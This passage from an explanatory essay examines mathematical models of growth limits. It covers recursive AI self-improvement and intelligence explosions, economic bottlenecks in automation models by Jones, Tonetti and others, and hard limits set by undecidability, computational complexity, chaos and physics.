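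The finite-effort test applies here too, because the equation for the number of ingredients in *Recipes and Economic Growth* has the same form as the one for knowledge in Jones's 1995 law. If total effective effort is finite, researchers get through only finitely many ingredients, and the best recipe they ever find is no better than the best of a finite number. If effort never runs out, there is a ceiling only if the distribution of recipe quality has an upper limit. We can't learn whether it does from the ideas tried so far, since a distribution that stopped just above today's best idea could have produced the same record. Jones's general theorem on combinatorial growth can't settle it either, because it applies only to distributions without an upper limit.

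### When growth supplies its own effort

In Jones's law, researchers are an input from outside. Under *recursive self-improvement*, where AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, growth supplies part of its own effort. Ord describes a simple way to model this. If AI systems do all the research, their total labour is the computing power they have, C, times the efficiency with which they use it, A. Replacing L with C · A in Jones's law gives

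dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant and λ = 1, then setting β = 1 makes the exponent on A equal to 1, and efficiency grows exponentially. A constant number of human researchers would have produced linear growth. With β = 3, the exponent is −1, as in the law from the start of this section, and efficiency grows as the square root of time. With constant human researchers, it would grow as the cube root. The feedback speeds growth in both cases, but it produces an explosion only if β is below λ. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on the returns to AI research, but efficiency has no ceiling in any of these cases.

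For laws in which speed depends only on the level, Ord tests for explosions using the same integral of dA/f(A) that we used for the zero-speed test, but extended to infinity. If the total is finite, which he calls the *blow-up condition*, the level passes every finite value before some fixed date. A speed of A² meets this condition, and starting from A = 1, the level reaches infinity in one unit of time. A speed of A · log A does not meet it, although growth under that law outruns every exponential. If the integral becomes infinite at a finite level, there is a ceiling. If it stays finite for every finite level but becomes infinite when extended to infinity, growth is endless but never explodes. If it remains finite all the way to infinity, the level blows up.

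Real improvement comes in rounds, and Ord argues that this makes a blow-up much harder. In his more realistic model, each round has a generation time and adds some amount to A. A blow-up requires that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, which he calls the *Zeno condition*, and that their gains add up to an unlimited total, which he calls the *boundlessness condition*.

| | Gains add up without limit | Gains add up to a finite total |
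|---|---|---|
| **Rounds take endless time in total** | Growth for ever, with no blow-up | A ceiling, approached for ever |
| **Rounds fit into a finite time** | Blow-up by a fixed date | A ceiling, approached by a fixed date |

The two conditions are independent, and meeting one does not make up for failing the other. In Ord's examples, gains can be extremely large without causing a blow-up if generation times shrink only as 1/n. If generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, gains as small as 1/n are enough to cause one. If the first generation takes one year, that blow-up would come after about a century.

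Only the boundlessness condition determines whether growth has a ceiling. If the gains from successive rounds fall as 1/n², they add up to less than 1.645 times the first gain, even if the rounds take no time. If they fall as 1/n, the total grows without limit, even if every round takes a thousand years.

An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a minimum time for each doubling slows growth without stopping it. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that there are exactly four a year. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year, with no limit on the level it can reach. Computers become a million times faster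 after less than eight years instead of less than four.

Ord sketches four phases that an explosion with such a floor might go through. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach the floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and the curve flattens into an S. An observer could easily mistake the end of the second phase, when the growth rate stops rising, for the start of the fourth, when it starts falling. But at the end of the second phase, the ceiling may still be many orders of magnitude away.

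### Ceilings that the equations leave out

Most of the laws in this section are *power laws*, in which speed is proportional to the level raised to some exponent. A power law is above zero at every level, so it never fails the zero-speed test. Ord warns that diminishing returns cannot halt growth in the standard models, but only because economists chose this form. Such a model is therefore not evidence that research has no ceiling.

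A very small change to the equation can cap growth. If we subtract 0.001 from the speed of 1/A, perhaps because a larger body of knowledge takes more work to maintain, the speed falls to zero at A = 1,000. Starting from 1, A reaches 10 at t = 49.8 instead of 49.5, and 100 at about t = 5,360 instead of 5,000. Someone with data up to A = 10 would have to measure progress to within 1% to notice any difference. Yet A eventually passes 1,000 only under the original equation.

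Ord warns, for the same reason, that existing data cannot settle whether growth will run away, because the blow-up condition covers every level up to infinity. Even a rising growth rate does not guarantee a blow-up. If the capability of AI systems grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would not blow up even if the pattern continued.

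Ord thinks local measurements can still be useful. One such measurement is the *elasticity* of speed, the percentage by which speed changes when the level rises by 1%. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and recommends watching how the elasticity changes. This can also help detect a ceiling. Under the 1/A law, the elasticity is −1 at every level. In the version with a ceiling, it is −1.01 at level 10, −1.1 at level 100 and −2 at level 500, and it falls without limit as the level approaches the ceiling of 1,000. A falling elasticity is therefore a better warning of a ceiling than diminishing returns alone, although in this example the fall is slight until the level is well on its way to the ceiling.

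## When one unsolved problem holds back all the others

The growth laws above treat progress as a single quantity, but most output needs many inputs, and improving one may achieve little if another does not improve. A failed rubber seal, or O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the O-ring as an example of a weak link, or *bottleneck*, which is a necessary input that other inputs cannot easily replace.

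An unsolved problem can create a bottleneck by keeping one input from improving while the others improve. Whether growth then slows or stops depends on how hard that input is to replace and whether it ever improves.

### What an unlimited input is worth

Economists usually describe bottlenecks with the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs it is

Y = (a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

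Y is output, X is the amount of the input that improves, and Z is the amount of everything else. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how important X is. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The exponent ρ is only shorthand to keep the equation readable.

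The inputs work only in fixed proportions when σ is zero, like flour and eggs in a recipe, and replace each other perfectly when σ is infinite, like two brands of flour. If σ is 1 or more, increasing X alone can raise output without limit. If σ is less than 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks toward zero as X grows, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on Z.

The case σ = 0.5 has a simple interpretation, because ρ is then −1 and the equation becomes

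1/Y = a/X + (1 − a)/Z

A job with two stages, one after the other, takes as long as the two stages combined. If a research project spends half its time on calculations and half on laboratory work, an infinitely fast computer would only double the project's speed.

To get the general result, let s be the share of total income that goes to X at the start. In competitive markets, s equals aX^ρ/Y^ρ. As X becomes infinite, that part of the sum disappears and only the fraction 1 − s is left. Raising what is left to the power 1/ρ gives

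new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes when one input is infinite and the rest stay fixed.

| Initial share of the input | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 38 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 512 |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the formula to estimate how much output would rise if AI made one kind of work infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% if it is 0.3. They estimate that all the work a person could do remotely with a computer makes up about a third of output. Making that work infinitely productive would add less than a fifth to output if σ is 0.3, but would multiply output by 38 if σ is 0.9. Two people who agree about what AI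 will be able to do could therefore still disagree widely about its effect on the economy, if they assume different values of σ.

These gains are on the low side because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed. If AI takes over half of all tasks, the people who did them can move to the other half. Suppose workers start out spread evenly over all tasks and σ is 0.5. Infinite productivity on half the tasks then doubles output, and moving the freed workers doubles it again. In general, moving all the freed workers to the remaining tasks changes the exponent from −σ/(1−σ) to −1/(1−σ). Output still has a ceiling, but a much higher one. With 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, the ceiling is 3.6 times the original output if nobody moves and 72 times if everybody does.

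### Fixed, slow and solved bottlenecks

So far, Z has stayed fixed. The three cases below compare that with a Z that improves, using σ = 0.5, equal weights, and an input X that grows by 5% a year. In the first case, Z never improves. In the second, it improves by 0.5% a year. In the third, Z is stuck for a century until someone solves the problem, and then it also grows by 5% a year.

| Year | Z fixed for ever | Z improves slowly | Z stuck until year 100 |
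|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 200 | just under 2 | 5.4 | 295 |
| 500 | just under 2 | 24 | 960 million |

When σ is below one, a bottleneck that never improves caps output. If the bottleneck improves slowly, it sets the long-run growth rate, so output in this example ends up growing at 0.5% a year however fast everything else improves. If someone eventually solves it, it only delays growth, in this example by about a century.

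Output initially grows at 2.5% a year in the first and third cases and at 2.75% in the second. By year 50, the first and third cases are still identical, and their growth has fallen below 0.4%. No measurement of output up to year 100 could distinguish a permanent cap from a problem that is about to be solved.

### The American economy as a chain of tasks

Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the United States. They replace the two inputs with a very large number of tasks, all of them essential, and combine these with the same equation. People and machines can replace each other perfectly within a task:

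output of a task = machine productivity × capital + worker productivity × labour

A firm automates the task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

Jones and Tonetti's approach builds on Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. By their summary, that paper's model keeps the productivity of machines and workers at each task fixed and takes the pace of automation as given. Bottlenecks may hold growth back, but explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti's own model lets machines and people improve at different speeds.

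This leads to a surprising result about the past. Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because firms switch just when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since the task now benefits from fast-improving machines. Growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain) therefore has two parts:

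productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received an average of 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. By these estimates, the growth in productivity came from machines improving faster than people.

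They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had only done the tasks they already did in 1950. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Further progress on those tasks would have been worth less and less, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of 42%. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1987, motor manufacturing would have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth over the next three decades, and the computer industry at least 20%.

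The weakest part of the analysis is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated, decade by decade. In private business, the automated share rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth largely disappears. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used the same test to attribute essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation, but a summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) puts automation's part in economic growth at "around half". Saying that automation drove a large part of growth is about as precise as this evidence allows.

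### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which raises the productivity of machines and, more slowly, of people. Better machines take over more tasks, and the higher output then pays for more research. The first scenario continues the historical pattern of private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

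| | Past patterns continue | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |

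The slow scenario leaves average income in 2060 only 13% higher than steady growth would have. These estimates are also still changing. In May, Jones showed a version in which the fast scenario reached 13% growth at the point where the March version had 9.6%. Infinite income is impossible, so the fast scenario must break down before 2060. The model has no land, energy or raw materials that could run short.

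Each scenario has a variant in which machines never learn to do the last 3% of tasks. Those tasks then become the bottleneck, and in the slow scenario growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at them. This is the slow bottleneck from the previous table. It would cap income per person only if people stopped improving at those tasks. They chose the 0.5% by introspection, so their model offers little evidence about how severe such a bottleneck would be.

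In the slow scenario, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines end up doing all tasks or only 97% of them. Even with perfect records of output, an economist in 2090 could not tell which outcome was coming.

### Objections to the slow scenario

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to the January version, in which output in 2040 was just 4% higher than with steady growth. Coey accepts the historical exercise but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon, and he suggests five changes to the model.

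The most important change to the model would be to let innovation target bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task at once. In reality, improving a task that holds back the whole economy becomes extremely valuable, so firms would direct research towards it and progress on it would tend to speed up. This works only where money and talent can produce progress, and an unsolved problem may be a bottleneck precisely because they have not.

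Coey also points out that the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that makes AI research faster. The parameters of research might also change if AI helps scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. The fast scenario in the March version partly addresses this concern by dropping the assumption that the whole economy will keep its historical pace, but it still has only one stock of ideas.

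His fourth change is to add digital workers, which accumulate through investment in AI. In the equations they are another kind of capital, so they matter only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if their number grows faster. The fifth concerns tasks that people and machines do together. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician better at the parts of the job that stay human, people could improve much faster than 0.5% a year, and long-run growth in the 97% variant would rise too. Coey has not built a model with these changes, and he concedes that suggesting them is far easier than building one.

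People also disagree about when machines will be able to do every essential task, and changing the equations would not settle that. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Someone who expects general-purpose robots to do such work by the early 2030s can accept their production function and still reject their slow scenario. Once machines can do every essential task, the slow improvement of people no longer holds anything back, and the next bottleneck is probably energy or materials. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain very little about recent AI.

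### Physical work as the last bottleneck

The economist Pascual Restrepo defines a bottleneck differently in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). As Bara (2025) restates it in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. AI then eventually automates all bottleneck work, and wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker.

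Restrepo's definition is broader than the one used so far. In the constant-elasticity function, one more unit of an input adds an amount of output proportional to (output / input)^(1/σ). If output grows without limit while the input stays fixed, that amount also grows without limit, for any finite σ. An input can therefore be a bottleneck in his sense even when σ is 1 or 2, although it could never cap output at those values. His definition covers work that stays worth doing, much of which would not limit growth.

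Bara's extension divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that physical tasks take far more computing power to automate, in some cases an infinite amount. This follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. If some essential physical work can never be automated, workers keep a constant share of income for ever. Output still has no ceiling, because Bara sets σ between cognitive and physical work to 1. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, output grows half as fast as computing power. If σ were 0.5, the same fixed amount of physical work would cap output at twice its starting level.

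In Bara's numerical example, machines can eventually do every task, but physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines could do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The computing requirements are rough guesses, and the example assumes a workforce of only about half a million people. A workforce a thousand times as large would delay both dates by about 35 years. Because physical work needs a finite amount of computing power, it causes a long delay in this example rather than a cap.

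### Automating fast enough

Growth can continue even if a bottleneck never disappears completely. Suppose that AI takes over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, and that σ is 0.5. Some tasks are always left for people, but people concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, so the ceiling on output rises by about 10% a year for ever. If automation instead stopped permanently at 95% of tasks, the ceiling would stay at 400 times what people alone could produce. In the long run, growth depends on whether the human part keeps shrinking, and how fast.

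Jones and Tonetti count Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the economists who highlight the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates both goods and ideas. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop and uses a task model to study why the speed of automation matters. That paper is the counterpart to the slow scenario, in which the same kind of feedback exists but automation takes most of a century to make a visible difference.

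Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research. He starts from Jones's law for the growth of knowledge but replaces the number of researchers with research capacity, which combines human researchers and AI. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. In the standard law, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For the same reason, more copies of an AI system cannot make up for tasks it is unable to do.

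Capability sets a ceiling on research capacity:

ceiling = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The exponent is the one given above for when everybody moves to the remaining tasks. Efficiency determines how close research gets to the ceiling. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, his formulas give the following research capacity, where human researchers alone have a capacity of 1.

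| AI labour, relative to human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

In the first column, going from 100 times to unlimited AI labour barely helps, because people still have to do half the work. In the top row, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing, because there is too little AI labour to cover them.

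An intelligence explosion from better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of people fixed, therefore requires each doubling of the research done so far to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling set by capability. Tadepalli calls these multiples "returns" and estimates them from recent data. Capability is harder to measure than efficiency. He uses the growth of METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

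His central estimates are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. The 95% ranges are very wide, at 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52 respectively. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer finding. In this model, the tighter constraint is therefore probably efficiency, not the human tasks that AI cannot yet do, which most people would name as the bottleneck.

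That conclusion depends little on σ. Setting it to zero, so that no research task can make up for another, would lower the central estimate for capability only to about 1.35. The conclusion depends much more on whether time horizons measured on software and research tasks are relevant to the rest of a researcher's job. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could be the real bottleneck.

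In Tadepalli's model, if one of the returns falls below 1, the explosion fails and the growth rate of AI technology declines towards zero. But human researchers keep working, so total research effort is unlimited and, by the finite-effort test, the level of technology keeps rising without a ceiling.

### How to test a supposed bottleneck

Whether a problem is essential depends on how broadly we describe it. Jones and Tonetti separate tasks, which are permanent, from the procedures for doing them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a GPS-guided tractor. Many unsolved problems block one procedure but not the task itself. Engineers never learned to make vacuum tubes microscopic, but this did not cap computing because transistors did the same job. We can test whether a problem is essential by naming the task behind it and listing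 every other way of doing that task, including ways that are now too expensive. If any of them can be scaled up, the problem raises costs but does not cap output.

To find out whether a bottleneck is fixed, it is better to measure the stuck input than total output. In the example with slow and fixed bottlenecks, the slowly improving input is 28% better after 50 years while the fixed one has not changed, so the two are easy to tell apart. Twenty years without progress is weak evidence of a fixed bottleneck if only a few dozen people worked on the problem, and considerably stronger evidence if thousands did. Even then, a long standstill doesn't rule out a solution in year 100.

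The elasticity is the hardest of the three to establish, but income shares can help us estimate it. If σ is below one, an input's share of income falls as the input becomes more abundant. For example, if an input that receives half of all income becomes ten times as plentiful relative to everything else, its share drops to under 0.5% if σ is 0.3, to 9% if σ is 0.5, and to 44% if σ is 0.9. If σ is above one, the share rises.

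Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, despite the huge growth in computing power. They take this as a sign that σ is below one, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence for their value of 0.3. If computing power grew even a hundredfold relative to other inputs over that period, the two-input formula would put σ at about 0.92. Computers also took over new tasks, which kept their share from falling further, so σ for a fixed set of tasks is lower, but these figures don't show how much lower. Jones and Tonetti rely more on studies of capital and labour as a whole. One review puts the elasticity at 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these estimates are upper limits for σ, because firms that can automate further tasks have more ways to replace labour than the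 task equation alone allows.

The same argument is a reason to run the test over a period as long as the forecast. An input that nothing can replace this year may have several substitutes in thirty years, so a low elasticity measured over a short period is poor evidence for a permanent cap. Most unsolved scientific problems have no income share, but project time can be used instead. If a laboratory automates one stage of its work and the time for a whole project falls only by the time that stage used to take, the stages behave like a chain with σ at 0.5. If project time falls by more, the researchers have found a way to use the faster stage in place of a slower one.

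## Limits that no amount of effort can pass

Many supposed bottlenecks block only one way of doing a task. But a few obstacles follow from logic, mathematics or the laws of physics, and no amount of money, talent or time can remove them. Each sets a hard limit, though often on something narrower than the growth people care about.

### Undecidable problems

A computer program either finishes or runs for ever. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines which will happen. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists, so mathematicians call the problem *undecidable*.

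To prove this, suppose such a procedure, H, exists. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D loops for ever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if it is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot be right about every program.

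Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but his result does not limit how many cases people can decide. A program without loops or other repetition always halts, and there are infinitely many such programs. Other cases need a proof, and a mathematician who gets stuck can look for a new method. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is false. Somebody may yet settle that case by proving or disproving the conjecture.

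The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. Ord points out that the functions a Turing machine can compute are no longer a special class in finite settings, where a lookup table could compute them too. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2^n steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. But for one kilobyte of memory, 2^n has 2,467 digits, so the obstacle in practice is time.

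### Problems that take too long

*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) names only uncomputability and the physical limits of matter as bounds on the growth of computer simulation. It omits problems that a computer could solve in principle but not in any reasonable time.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. The class *NP* contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a polynomial number of steps. For example, a completed large sudoku is easy to check, but solving one seems much harder. The *P versus NP* question is whether every problem that is quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has proved the answer, but most experts expect it to be no. An *NP-hard*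 problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if the experts are right, no algorithm can solve every instance of one in polynomial time.

Suppose a problem takes 2^n steps, as when a computer has to try every setting of n on-off switches. With a thousand times the computing power, it can handle only about 10 more switches in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table compares this algorithm with two others.

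| Steps available | Largest n at 2^n steps | At 1.1^n steps | At n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 39 | 289 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | 49 | 362 | 100,000 |
| 10^18 | 59 | 434 | 1 million |
| 1.35 × 10^120 | 399 | about 2,900 | about 10^40 |

The last row is the total number of bits that any civilisation could ever process, according to *Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman. It counts each bit as one step. Even a computer that took all of those roughly 10^120 steps could not try every setting of 400 switches. But an algorithm that takes 1.1^n steps for n switches can handle more switches in 10^18 steps than trying every setting can in 10^120.

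Hardness of this kind slows growth, but caps it only if computing power has a limit. If computing power grows exponentially, the size n of the problems that can be solved still grows linearly.

### Does hardness cap superintelligence?

Some writers argue that computational hardness limits what intelligence can achieve. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes computational complexity as a sturdier basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do. The essayist Gwern gives the fullest reply to the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, after first restating it. In Gwern's restatement, most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, so anyone can solve only small instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals, earns only slightly more from doing so and has only slightly more effect on the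 world in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers nearly all of them questionable or false.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied the argument to AI research. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This cannot be right as stated because, as Gwern notes, the AI could copy itself. Naam probably got 70% by dividing √2 by 2. But the team, at level 1, had already built a system at level 2, so an AI with twice the team's ability should be able to build one at level 2√2, or about 2.83.

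On that reading, each new system reaches a level of

2 · √(C · I)

where I is its designer's level and C is the computing power available, relative to what the first team had. With C fixed at 1, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and they approach a ceiling of 4. This is the pattern in Naam's second post, where almost any difficulty steeper than linear made intelligence level off. But if computing power doubles with each generation, the levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit. The ceiling in this model therefore comes from the fixed computing power, which is also Gwern's diagnosis.

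Most of Gwern's other replies are about how little a hardness result rules out. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that such results mainly concern deterministic algorithms that solve every instance of a problem, in the limit of large inputs. Few practical tasks demand that much. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved it exactly for a case with 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. Typical cases can also be far easier than the worst. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form. Trying every setting would have become impractical at about 60 variables.

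People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. A spy agency that cannot break a cipher can steal the key or intercept the computer in the post, as Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The cipher's difficulty limits only what the agency can learn from the encrypted message itself.

Gwern's last group of replies argues that a small advantage can decide a contest and that repeated small advantages accumulate. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, while the strongest human player, Magnus Carlsen, had peaked at about 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern puts its chance of winning a five-game match at 99.8%. Chess and Go are computationally hard, and machines beat people at both without playing perfectly. He also quotes the computer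 scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that if P differs from NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to machines, so robots would only need better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity.

These replies defeat the claim that complexity theory keeps AI near the human level, but they are weaker against the claim that some problems will remain out of reach. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* argues that complexity classes are a decent guide to difficulty, especially when a result covers typical cases and approximate answers. Worst-case results for exact answers, the kind people usually cite, are a much poorer guide.

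### Chaotic systems and experiments

Forecasting a chaotic system runs into a similar barrier, because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely keeps the forecast useful for another ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold gain adds another 20 days. On this simple model the forecast horizon has no ceiling, but it grows only as the logarithm of precision. However, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in weather, errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, which can make the horizon finite however precise the measurements are.

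Such a ceiling would apply to detailed forecasts of the system when it is left alone. Climate averages can remain predictable even when the weather on a given day is not, and people can often intervene. Nobody can predict far ahead which way a stick balanced on a palm will fall, but small movements of the hand keep it up. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture around 1950 in which John von Neumann hoped to manage the weather in a similar way, by predicting the stable processes and controlling the unstable ones. This approach requires the power to intervene in the right places.

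Knowledge of the world also requires observation. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments, because reasoning alone cannot choose between two theories that fit all existing data equally well. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of candidates, so finding the right theory among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 perfectly chosen experiments on average, and among a billion about 30. A better reasoner would waste fewer experiments but could not go below that minimum. It would also have to wait ten years to learn a drug's ten-year effects, unless faster evidence could replace the trial.

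Intelligence cannot replace every experiment, so some kinds of research take a minimum amount of time. Experiments can keep improving, so they slow growth without capping it. Knowledge would reach a limit if experiments stopped, or if the remaining questions were about things nobody could ever observe.

### Heat and computation

The physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for destroying information. Erasing one bit releases at least

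k_B · T · ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Landauer showed that only irreversible operations, those whose inputs cannot be recovered from their outputs, must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. Von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation had to do so, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible operations alone. Computers that work this way could in principle perform more calculations per joule than Landauer's bound would otherwise allow, although building them at scale is an unsolved engineering problem.

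Lloyd's own limit applies to reversible computers as well. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can perform at most

2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses its entire mass as energy, E = mc². It could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not help, because each would run correspondingly slower. The laptop's entropy also limits its memory, to about 10^31 bits if it has a volume of one litre.

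Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach these limits. *The future of growth* quotes his estimate that computers starting at 10^10 operations per second would take about 250 years to reach them if their power kept doubling every two years. The limit caps how fast a kilogram of matter can compute, so a civilisation that reached it could still compute more by using more matter.

### From one planet to the accessible universe

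Energy use on Earth meets a limit much earlier. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies that the world now uses about 660 exajoules of primary energy a year, or an average of 21 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs roughly 5,800 times as much from the Sun.

A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If energy use grew 2% a year, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 200 years and warm the Earth by about 0.7 °C, assuming nothing else changed. It would equal absorbed sunlight in about 430 years, raising the average surface temperature from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. Solar panels add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they cannot collect more than arrives. Energy use on Earth therefore has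 a ceiling of a few thousand times today's level. Economic output could grow by more than that if people kept getting more value from each joule.

Leaving the planet raises the limit on energy use. *The future of growth* reports calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy for energy use that grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. Growth at that rate would require solar panels on all land in under 350 years, the entire output of the Sun within 1,350 years, and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. The last date is impossible, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

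The speed of light is a different sort of limit, because it rules out permanent exponential growth in resources but sets no ceiling on them. A civilisation that expands in every direction at that speed occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so its resources can grow at most as t³. Their growth rate is then 3/t, which falls below 2% a year after 150 years and to 0.3% after a thousand. After a million years of expansion, the next doubling takes another 260,000 years.

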